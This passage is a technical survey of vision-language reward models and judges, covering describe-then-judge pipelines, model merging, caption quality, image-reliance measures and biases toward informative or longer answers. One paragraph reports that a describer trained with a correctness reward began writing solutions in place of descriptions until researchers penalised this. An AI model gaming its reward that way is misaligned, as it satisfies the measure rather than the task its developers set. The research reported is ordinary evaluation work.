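The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the answer people ranked first. If four answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the top-ranked answer scores 2 and the other three score 0, the probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. With two answers, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry style loss.

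The model reads from left to right, so an answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it. The researchers shuffle the answers during training to discourage the model from favoring any position.

With four answers, this method cuts computation by up to a factor of 4.0 and time by up to a factor of 3.9. That weakens the efficiency argument for descriptions when a developer scores many answers to the same question together, as in best-of-N selection. A stored description still has an advantage when new answers arrive over months.

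The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Training on 436,000 examples raised the macro average of Molmo2-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 59.6% to 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, but the same method raised Qwen3-VL-4B's only from 61.4% to 63.3%. In a separate comparison of scoring methods, joint scoring was more accurate than separate scoring with Molmo2-4B (62.1% to 57.7%) but less accurate with Qwen3-VL-4B (63.6% to 67.4%). The 82.2% therefore seems to depend a lot on one combination of model and training, and is poor evidence that joint scoring is generally more accurate.

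### The newest frontier results

*You Only Judge Once* also reports the most recent VL-RewardBench figures for leading commercial models, with macro averages of 75.0% for GPT-5, 70.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 68.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well score higher. None of the three was specially trained as a judge for this test, yet GPT-5 beat every trained judge in the table above on a single verdict.

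On the researchers' own image benchmark, GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 87.1% of the time, and the trained Molmo2-4B model did so 62.5% of the time. GPT-5 had written some of the answers, which could have helped it. Even so, the small model's lead on VL-RewardBench does not make it the better judge in general.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 shows a similar rise among general-purpose models. Hu and colleagues measured average accuracies of 59.7% for GPT-4o, 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.2% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% on each of the four subtasks. Human accuracy was above 90%. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model tested, averaged 64.6%. Kumar and colleagues later reached 77.0% with a model of about the same size that they trained as a judge.

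The improvement was larger than average on multimodal reasoning, the subtask closest to judging answers about an image. GPT-4o scored 51.9%, barely above chance, while GPT-5 scored 70.2%. Some answers in this subtask include images, such as sketches made while solving a problem, and judges tend to prefer those answers. Hu and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy was 27.7 to 49.3 points higher when people preferred the answer with images than when they preferred the text-only answer.

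The newest result, which *RubricRM* reported in August 2026, covers only images made from text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% on that subtask, the same figure Hu and colleagues had reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so there is no sign of progress between the two versions on this task.

### Giving a native judge the skills of a text judge

Vision-language models have narrowed the gap with language models in judging answers, which weakens the main argument for using written descriptions. On RewardBench, a text-only benchmark, Wang and colleagues report 90.1% for Skywork-VL Reward, a vision-language model, and 93.1% for the best text-only reward models they list. Developers can also transfer judging skill from text to a model that views images, without collecting human preferences about images.

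In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge answers using about 1,000 text-only examples. An existing text judge produces the examples by comparing pairs of text answers and explaining its ratings. The researchers discard examples whose ratings disagree with GPT-4o's and favour those with longer reasoning. They convert the examples into several formats so that the model learns both to score one answer and to compare two. When the trained model judges answers about an image, it receives the image directly.

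The idea is that a vision-language model processes text and images in a partly shared form, so a habit learned on one may carry over to the other. On VL-RewardBench, overall accuracy rose from 36.3% to 48.6%, with gains of 14.7 points on reasoning and 10.3 on hallucination. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the average correlation with human scores doubled, from 0.165 to 0.332.

The order of the training text mattered. A version that Ko and colleagues trained to give its verdict before its reasons scored only 39.3% on VL-RewardBench. Training on more text examples kept improving judging on text benchmarks but reduced accuracy on image benchmarks, apparently because the model lost some of its ability to process images. A version trained on 1,000 examples with images scored 43.8%, but those examples were probably of lower quality, so the result does not show that text is better training material.

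The 12-point gain is less impressive next to other measurements of the same starting model. Wang and colleagues measured 48.0% overall for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost exactly what Ko and colleagues report after training. Ko and colleagues' score for Gemini-2.5-Pro, a macro average of 48.8%, is also far below the 70.5% in *You Only Judge Once*. VL-RewardBench changed shortly after Ko and colleagues finished their experiments, which may explain some of these differences. Some of the gain may also come from learning to follow a judging prompt properly, which would be useful but a smaller achievement than learning to weigh answers.

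Model merging needs no further training at all. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, combine two descendants of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One is Llama-3.2-Vision, which accepts images. The other is Tulu-2.5-RM, a scalar reward model trained on preferences about text. Because they have a common ancestor, each weight in one model's language component has a counterpart in the other's, and the researchers can combine them one by one:

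merged = original + λ × (vision model − original) + λ × (reward model − original)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 in the vision model and 0.47 in the reward model. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. The merged model keeps the visual encoder from the vision model and the scoring layer from the reward model.

The two sets of changes can interfere with each other. A variant called DARE sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, multiplying them by 2.5 if it drops 60%. The researchers chose the settings using 400 sample pairs. Each merging method took a few hours of processor time.

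Li, Lin and colleagues also used the same two models for describe-then-judge. Llama-3.2-Vision was given the question and described the image, and Tulu-2.5-RM scored the answers from that description. The earlier experiments with captions lacked this comparison on VL-RewardBench.

| Arrangement | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision as native judge | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
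| Tulu-2.5-RM as blind judge | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 |
| Describe-then-judge | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Best merged model | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 |

The merged model beat describe-then-judge by 15.9 points overall, mostly because it did better on hallucination. In one example, the question was what remained on a tray, which held only fries. The text reward model gave a higher score to an answer that mentioned two hot dogs and some fries. The merged model scored the correct answer much higher.

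This is strong evidence against one form of describe-then-judge, but an 11-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions, and the text reward model had not learned to check answers against a description. A careful human caption and a capable generative judge might do much better.

Merging is also less dependable than it appears from the table. With a different text reward model, Tulu-3-RM, the best merged model reached 66.0% on VL-RewardBench, but it was right only 28.3% of the time when choosing among eight answers to questions about text in photographs, from the TextVQA dataset. A random choice was right 48.2% of the time, and describe-then-judge 38.3%. Describe-then-judge also did slightly better with both reward models on the part of MMMU-Pro where the question appears only inside the image. A description can copy out the question, which may be what a text reward model needs most.

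### Accuracy and use of the image

A judge can be more accurate without making better use of the image. Skywork-VL Reward's loss and R1-Reward's result term both reward a correct verdict regardless of how the model reaches it. If inserted errors tend to differ in style from true statements, a judge can learn to recognise them by that style without checking the image.

Defenders of native judges can reply that most pairs in VL-RewardBench were included because they misled several models, so the obvious clues in the wording often point to the wrong answer. This makes it harder for an untrained judge to score well by relying on those clues. It is a weaker safeguard against a judge trained on similar pairs, which could learn to reject the answer that looks better.

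Withholding the image from the same judge helps separate these explanations. Li, Lin and colleagues did this with the merged model that scored 59.7% on VL-RewardBench, and its accuracy fell to 44.5%. But when the same model chose among eight answers on the standard part of MMMU-Pro, it was right 30.3% of the time with the image and 32.1% without it.

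## What a description leaves out or gets wrong

A judge working from a description has only what the describer wrote, while a native judge has the whole image in its input, though it may make little use of it. How much this difference matters depends on the description and on how well each judge can use its input.

### The information argument

Write Y for the answer people prefer, I for the image and D for a description computed from it. The mutual information MI(X; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from knowing X. For a given question and pair of answers:

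MI(D; Y) ≤ MI(I; Y)

A description D made only from an image can't contain any information about the right verdict that the image lacks, because anyone who has the image can run the describer on it and obtain D. This is the data-processing inequality. The limit doesn't apply to a describer with another source of information, such as a photographer who remembers the name of the park.

The inequality assumes a reader who can extract everything from the input, and real judges fall well short of that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited reader can gain instead. If V is the set of prediction rules the reader is able to apply, then:

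usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂(probability assigned to the true Y) that any rule in V achieves when given X. H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the rules are not given X.

Suppose people prefer each of two answers half the time, so a judge with no other input has 1 bit of uncertainty about which one they prefer. With the image, this judge can at best pick the preferred answer with 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time, which leaves 0.97 bits. With a description, both figures rise to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits. For this judge, the description has 0.53 bits of usable information and the image has 0.03, even though the description came entirely from the image. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in the classical sense contains as much information as the plain text but is nearly useless to someone who can't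 decrypt it.

Vision-language models can be in a similar situation. *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on computer-generated scenes with everyday objects in one of four positions. On questions about position, the model scored 44.3% when it answered from the images, 73.0% when it first described each image in a separate conversation and then answered from its descriptions alone, and 99.3% with descriptions based on the true layout. The model could often report a position correctly but fail to use it when it had to look and answer in one step.

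However, the set-up favored descriptions, because the prompt asked for each object's category and location and the questions covered only those. Someone describing a busy photograph has no list of which details to include.

### Omission, misdescription and lost precision

*Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) studied models that answer questions about stored screenshots and photographs. One screenshot shows a small loading spinner beside the mouse cursor, and the question is what appears beside the cursor. GPT-4o-mini's description covers the desktop icons, the time and the date, but omits the spinner. Qwen3-VL-4B's description places the cursor over "a small gear icon".

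Suppose a judge has to choose between the answers "a loading spinner" and "a gear icon". With the first description, it can only go by the wording of the answers. With the second, it has written evidence for the wrong answer, and a careful judge will choose that answer. A better judge won't help, because this one is already using the description correctly.

A description sometimes includes doubts that its reader ignores. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small yellow cube is partly hidden. The describer wrote that the object's exact shape was difficult to identify but that it appeared cylindrical or rounded. A model that read this description answered "A cylinder", without qualification. The same model answered correctly when given the image.

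A description can also be true but too coarse. Another of Kim and colleagues' images shows a whiteboard with some crossed-out dates, and the question asks what shows that the plan was still under revision. Qwen3-VL-4B's description includes the dates but not the crossing-out, so a judge would have no support for the correct answer. Descriptions can also be too coarse about count, position, small text and texture. "Several bottles" doesn't help a judge choose between six and seven, and "a cup near a laptop" doesn't specify whether the cup is on the left or the right. "A food label" leaves open whether the product contains nuts, and "a grey jacket" could be wool or fleece.

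### Details that only an answer mentions

The describers in these examples had good instructions. Kim and colleagues asked them to include visible text, numbers and names, and to give enough detail that someone who couldn't see the image could answer questions about it. But the describers didn't know the questions, and they were limited to three to six sentences.

It is especially hard for a describer to anticipate which absences will matter. A photograph of a bench might show no inscription, dog or bicycle, and no describer would list everything it lacks. If an answer claims one of these is there, a generic description will rarely contradict it explicitly.

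A describer who has the question can focus on the part of the image that matters and report relevant absences, such as the missing name of the park. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) compares descriptions of exam images written with and without the question. GPT-4o's descriptions tended to be much shorter when it had the question, probably because it kept to what the question required.

A question-conditioned description can still miss claims that go beyond the question. Suppose the question is what a woman on a train is doing. One answer says she is reading a newspaper, and the other adds that she is wearing a wedding ring. The description may confirm the newspaper and never mention her hands. Only a candidate-conditioned text, such as the anchor that Zou and colleagues use, gives the describer a reason to check for the ring.

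Generic descriptions can also lower accuracy when the image is available. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) adds generated captions to the input of four vision-language models. The captions raised accuracy on questions about the whole scene, such as its layout or main objects, and lowered it on questions about a single small or peripheral object. Neutral filler, shuffled words and captions of unrelated images, all of the same length, didn't produce the gain, and none hurt accuracy on the detail questions as much as the real captions did. The content of the captions was therefore causing models to get details wrong that they had previously got right.

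### What captions preserve

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a caption can stand in for an image. Its 657 images are everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes relevant to robots. Three OpenAI models generated 33,027 multiple-choice questions about them, about 50 per image, from a list of 69 kinds of information that applications might need.

To remove questions that don't require the image, Yang and colleagues had a text-only model try each one ten times without it. They discarded any question the model answered correctly more often than a threshold slightly above chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the remaining questions against the images, and people reviewed those where the two models disagreed with each other or with the proposed answer.

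In the test, a vision-language model captions each image without knowing the questions, and the text-only Qwen2.5-72B answers them from the caption. Except on yes-or-no questions, Qwen can choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Declining scores 0.05 more than the expected score of a random guess, which comes to 0.30 when there are four options. This rule penalises a misleading caption more than an incomplete one, which would make sense for judging too.

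GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly from the images, and accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when Qwen2.5-72B answered from GPT-5's captions. The table shows the fall for four models.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Robotics scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
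| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably lose less. Some of the drop may also come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading captions, since it answered the questions from the captions, while each vision-language model answered directly from the image.

A model that answers questions about images well isn't necessarily good at describing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B differed in accuracy by 1.1 points when answering from the images, but answers based on their captions differed by 17.2 points. A developer who picks a describer by its score on ordinary visual questions could therefore choose a poor one.

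The supplement to *CaptionQA* breaks the results down by kind of detail. For photographs, average scores were 88% on the type of scene, about 75% on color and size, 58% on relative position, 55% on texture and material, 52% on orientation, and 45% on distance. On shopping pages, captions preserved brand names (85%) better than fine print (68%). Some of these details may also be harder to make out in the image itself, but the pattern fits the losses of precision described above.

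Longer captions help only up to a point. Lengthening them from about 20 words to more than 300 raised accuracy by an average of 33.8 points across 25 categories, but lengthening them further to about 500 added only 0.4. Longer captions also replace some omissions with errors. On spatial questions about photographs, switching from short to long captions cut the share of questions that Qwen2.5-72B declined to answer by 43.9 points but raised accuracy by only 35.3, so roughly a fifth of the additional answers were wrong.

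Yang and colleagues also tried giving the describer a list of everything to cover. Compared with a plain request for a very long caption, the list lowered accuracy in 23 of the 25 categories, and by 10.8 points on average. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form and gave much less information. Giving the describer a long checklist seems to work much less well than giving it the question.

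### Text pipelines against vision-language models

Fu and colleagues tested eight open vision-language models on nine benchmarks, replacing each image with a short caption written by InternVL3-14B. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image.

Part of the reason is that models do almost as well on some benchmarks without the image. On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions, the models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% with only the question, so a caption that works as well as the image there is weak evidence that captions preserve much. CountBench, which asks how many objects a picture shows, is a better test because the models averaged 78.6% with the image and 9.5% without it. Captions worked about as well as images there, so they apparently preserve simple counts quite often. Captions were a poorer substitute on CLEVR,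 the set of geometric scenes that includes the yellow cube, where accuracy was 88.8% with the image and 38.2% without it.

Kim and colleagues compared good captions with ordinary ones in 245 cases where the dataset's reference captions and other stored text together contained enough information to answer the question. Qwen3-VL-4B answered the questions from different versions of this material.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Cases with enough information to answer |
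|---|---|---|
| Original images | 53.9% | not measured |
| Reference captions | 75.6% | 100% |
| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.6% | 67.3% |
| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 46.9% | 60.8% |

The reference captions show that this model could do much better from text than from images, which is consistent with the idea of usable information. But captions that models wrote without knowing the question led to worse results than the images did. The 75.6% is also inflated, because the researchers selected cases that could be answered from the reference captions. The reference caption for the whiteboard even includes the answer to the question, that the crossed-out dates show a plan still being reworked.

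Text pipelines do better on mathematics and science, where much of the difficulty comes after the image has been read. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write a question-conditioned description and a tentative solution. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, then worked out the final answer. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 47.5%, compared with 42.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone.

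The researchers then trained the describer with a reward of 1 when a text-only model reached the right answer from its description, and 0 otherwise. The describer started writing solutions instead of descriptions, so they deducted 0.1 whenever a correct answer came from text that contained no description. After this training and further training on the tentative solutions, the pipeline reached 53.2%. A judge's describer could be trained with the same kind of reward, based on whether the judge is right, even though the judge's loss can't pass directly through the written text.

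Training also changed which kind of description worked best. Before training, generic descriptions gave better results than question-conditioned ones, which Gou and colleagues suggest was because the model had more practice at ordinary captioning. After training, question-conditioned descriptions did better, at 53.2% to 51.1%. A describer may need to learn how to use the question before it benefits from seeing it.

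Much of the pipeline's advantage comes from pairing an older vision-language model with a newer text model. With Qwen3-8B as the text model throughout, the pipeline outscored the vision-language model alone by 14.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, 11.2 for the 7-billion version and 3.7 for the 32-billion version. Larger models can still write useful descriptions. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model exceeded 75% accuracy on a large set of reasoning problems when the 32- or 72-billion version wrote the captions.

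### From answering questions to judging answers

These studies all test answering questions, not judging answers, so the losses don't carry over directly. Judging can need less from the description, because a partial one may be enough to rule out one of two answers, and even a guess between them has a fair chance of being right. But judging can also need more, because the answers may differ on something the question never raised. The judge in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* works from captions, but it checks whether a response fits the image the model was shown, not which of two answers is better.

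Take the earlier formula for describe-then-judge, with invented numbers: the judge is right 90% of the time when the description covers the decisive detail, and 40% of the time when it has to follow cues in the wording of the answers. At coverage c, its accuracy is:

0.9c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.5c

At c = 0.6, this is 70%. Now suppose a native judge acts on what it sees in a share u of cases and reads the image correctly in 85% of them. In the remaining cases it follows the same cues, so its accuracy is:

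0.85u + 0.4(1 − u) = 0.4 + 0.45u

A judge reading the description ties with the native judge when the description covers the decisive detail in a fraction c = 0.9u of cases. If u = 0.7, the native judge scores 71.5% and the required coverage is 63%. If u = 0.9, the native judge scores 80.5% and the required coverage is 81%.

A native judge that often fails to act on the image can therefore lose to a text judge whose descriptions miss over a third of the decisive details. Such failures may be common, since Zou and colleagues found that removing the image lowered their judges' accuracy by less than five points. Errors in the description increase the coverage the text judge needs. If it is right only 80% of the time when the description covers the decisive detail, it needs 79% coverage, up from 63%, to match the native judge at u = 0.7.

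Kim and colleagues' automatic captions contained enough information to answer in 61% to 67% of cases. If coverage were the same for judging, the text judge in the original example would score about 70% to 74%. That is close to the native judge's score at u = 0.7 but well below its score at u = 0.9.

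## Whether vision-language judges use the image

A native judge's main advantage over a text judge is that it can check an answer against the image. This ability helps little if the judge decides mostly from the wording of the answers. Researchers have tested whether judges use the image by removing, replacing or editing it and seeing whether the verdicts change.

### The image reliance score

The simplest test is the image reliance score, for which Zou and colleagues run a judge on the same pairs twice:

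image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The table gives the accuracy of six judges, as percentages, first without the image and then with it.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | Score | VL-RewardBench | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 → 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 → 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 → 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 → 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 → 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 → 59.46 | 4.02 |
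| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 → 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 → 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 → 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 → 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 → 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 → 56.01 | 1.88 |

No judge gained more than about four points from the image, and two did slightly worse with it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The small test by Chen and colleagues in 2024 had also suggested that judges gain little from the image, since GPT-4V did very well on pairs without ties when it couldn't see the image.

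The image adds little to GPT-4o's scores on these benchmarks, but not because the better answer is obvious from the text. If it were, judges should score close to 100% without the image, and GPT-4o scored only 65.46% without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Counting the human labels as 100% correct, the image could have added about 34.5 points, but it added one. On VL-RewardBench, it could have added 42 points and added three.

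A judge can't realistically score 100%, because some labels are wrong and some preferences are matters of taste that the image can't settle. But GPT-4o reached 75.8% on the same MLLM-as-a-Judge labels when it used BIRCH, in which the judge first corrects the answers against the image, so an improvement of at least nine points was possible.

Raw gaps can also make a judge look less dependent on the image than it is. *Same Reward, Different Skills* addresses this problem for models that answer questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, c, before comparing the two results:

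blind retention = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

If chance accuracy (c) is 50%, GPT-4o without the image retains 94% of its above-chance accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge but 71% on VL-RewardBench. Gemini-2.5-Flash retains only 59% on VL-RewardBench. Removing the image lowers its accuracy by just 2.5 points, but its accuracy with the image is only 6.3 points above chance. These ratios are rough because the filter in VL-RewardBench can push accuracy without the image below 50%.

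The six judges date from 2023 to 2025, and not every judge from those years relied so little on the image. Li, Lin and colleagues built a merged reward model that scored 15.2 points lower on VL-RewardBench when they withheld the image.

### Informativeness bias

If the image contributes so little, something in the text must be driving the verdicts. Zou and colleagues argue that it is informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They measure its influence in four steps:

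1. GPT-4o reads the question and both answers, without the image, and picks the more informative answer. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, and to ignore correctness.
2. The researchers split the pairs into those where people preferred the richer answer and those where people preferred the plainer one.
3. The judge under test, which does receive the image, compares the answers in every pair.
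4. The researchers subtract its accuracy on the second group from its accuracy on the first.

informativeness bias = accuracy when the richer answer is right − accuracy when the richer answer is wrong

The first step seems reliable. Human annotators picked the same answer as GPT-4o on 91 of 100 sampled pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o usually chose the richer answer, whether or not that answer was right. Its accuracy was 85.3% on pairs where the richer answer was right and 26.3% on pairs where it was wrong, a bias of 59.0 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash was less biased, with accuracies of 79.9% and 39.3%.

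This preference barely lowers the overall score because people preferred the richer answer in 68% of the pairs. Always choosing the richer answer would therefore score 68%, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with the image. When Zou and colleagues sampled the pairs so that the richer answer was wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

The image helped more on the pairs where the richer answer was wrong. Removing it also increased the bias, by up to 18.6 points. So these judges made some use of the image, but usually not enough to overcome their preference for detailed answers.

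Some of the measured bias could come from wrong labels. Suppose the richer answer is truly better in 75% of pairs and annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs at random. The plainer answer is then labeled the winner in 30% of pairs, and a quarter of those labels are wrong. A perfect judge would score 96% on pairs where the richer answer is labeled the winner and 75% on the others, an apparent bias of 21 points. Although Zou and colleagues corrected the errors they found, noise of this kind may well inflate the results, but it is far too small to explain an accuracy of 26.3%.

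Length may also explain the preference, since richer answers tend to be longer. Zou and colleagues calculate length bias in the same way, by comparing accuracy when the longer answer is right with accuracy when the shorter answer is right. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, well below each model's informativeness bias.

To separate length from informativeness, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information. They kept only the pairs that then differed by at most about five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length therefore accounts for part of the bias but probably not most of it. The test is imperfect because a judge may have rejected some of the padded answers for being repetitive.

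A later experiment avoids that problem by changing only the explanation attached to an answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. A model had answered 96 of them incorrectly and 84 correctly. Fourteen judges received the image and one answer at a time, and decided whether to accept the answer.

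| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

A plausible explanation made judges more willing to accept an answer, whether or not the answer was right. Overall accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would barely show this effect.

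Cai and colleagues separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The average rates in the table give a d′ of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain justification. Cai and colleagues calculated d′ for each judge and found no clear average change, so the explanations mainly made the judges more lenient.

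Generic filler had the opposite effect, making judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. This supports the view that specific, relevant detail matters more than length. In a pairwise comparison, extra leniency would largely cancel out if both answers had equally good explanations. It would do the most harm when only the wrong answer had a good explanation, as when a model invents an inscription on a park bench.

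### Text-only shortcuts in trained reward models

A judge trained on human preferences may not learn to use the image, because a scalar reward model can also lower its loss by rewarding features of the text.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained each reward model on one of three collections of answer pairs, then tested it on unseen pairs from all three. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V supplied the preferences. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations inserted. RLHF-V contains model answers that people corrected.

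The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from the collection they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID was right on every POVID test pair but only 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

When the researchers removed the images at test time, accuracy on the familiar collections fell by an average of only 2.8 points. Models that never received an image in training or testing came within 1.2 points of the ordinary ones. The text alone is evidently enough to identify most of the preferred answers in these collections.

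Length is one clue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs but only 31.5% of POVID's, so a model that learned from POVID to favor short answers would often be wrong on RLHF-V. There must be other clues, because the text-only models remained accurate on test sets balanced for length. In POVID, for instance, the inserted hallucinations often add description irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to penalize such description without checking whether it is true. This bias is nearly the reverse of informativeness bias and would be just as unreliable on new data.

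The 2.8-point drop applies only to familiar data, where these clues work. To find out what happens when they fail, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only version of each reward model on the same pairs. They then divided each unfamiliar test set into the pairs this version judged correctly and those it got wrong. The ordinary model, which was given the images, was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group than on the second, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points.

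Only part of that gap is due to shortcuts. Some pairs are hard or mislabelled, and two models that started from the same weights tend to get those wrong together. But a model that relied mainly on the image should do much better than this on pairs where the text is misleading.

Their remedy, shortcut-aware training, trains the two models side by side and gives more weight to pairs that the text-only twin finds difficult. With L for the ordinary model's loss on a pair and L_text for the twin's loss, the weight is:

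weight = L_text / (L + L_text)

The ordinary model then trains on its usual loss multiplied by this weight. Suppose its loss on a pair is 0.5. If the twin's loss is 2.0, the text points to the wrong answer and the weight is 0.80. If the twin's loss is 0.1, the text alone reveals the right answer and the weight is 0.17. A mislabelled pair often produces a high loss in both models, which gives a weight near 0.5. Weighting by the twin's loss alone would put more emphasis on labelling errors. The developer discards the twin after training, so the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

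Average accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar collections.

The method also helped when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills graded by GPT-4o, the answering model scored 43.4 without selection. It scored 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted version did. Reweighting reversed the drop, but 1.1 points over no selection is a small gain for generating 64 answers. The reweighted models trained on the other two collections did better.

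### Changed verdicts and newer judges

A small difference in accuracy doesn't prove that a judge ignored the image. If the image corrects 15 verdicts out of 100 and spoils 14 others, accuracy rises by one point although 29 verdicts changed. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, state the general rule for replacing the real image with a fixed one, such as a blank:

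|accuracy with the real image − accuracy with the fixed image| ≤ share of verdicts that change

The gap in accuracy therefore gives only a minimum for how often the image matters. But a changed verdict doesn't show that the judge understood the image. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models to label phrases such as "kicked the bucket" as literal or figurative, using the sentence alone and ignoring any picture. Adding a picture that matched the meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. These changes hardly affected agreement with people, which was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with an opposite one.

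A better test therefore includes a wrong image as well as a missing one. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, first with the right image and then with a black or unrelated one. If the score falls from y to ŷ, their measure is the average of:

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

A fall from 9 to 3 counts as 6/8, or 0.75. A score that stays the same or rises counts as 0, and the average leaves out answers that already had the lowest score.

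| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.423 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 |

Among the newer judges, when the image no longer supported the answer, Gemini-3-Pro withdrew nearly all the credit it had given, while GPT-5.1 withdrew less than a third.

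Gemini-2.5-Flash reacted strongly to an unrelated image here, yet it gained only about two points from having the image in the pairwise tests by Zou and colleagues. Both results can be true because a judge that detects a mismatched image can lower every answer's score equally, without changing which of two answers it prefers. Detecting a mismatched image is also much easier than detecting one wrong detail in an answer.

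Khanbayov and Kurban test for that finer skill by editing the image. They take a piece of reasoning about, say, a bar chart and insert one false visual claim. They then edit the chart so that the claim becomes true, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. Their score subtracts the verdicts that change when they merely re-encode the image:

verdict grounding score = share changed by the edit − share changed by re-encoding

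A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.2-Vision scored −0.01, GPT-4o 0.43 and Gemini-3.5-Flash 0.70. Gemini-3.5-Flash, tested in August 2026, was the newest of the nine judges in the main comparison and scored highest.

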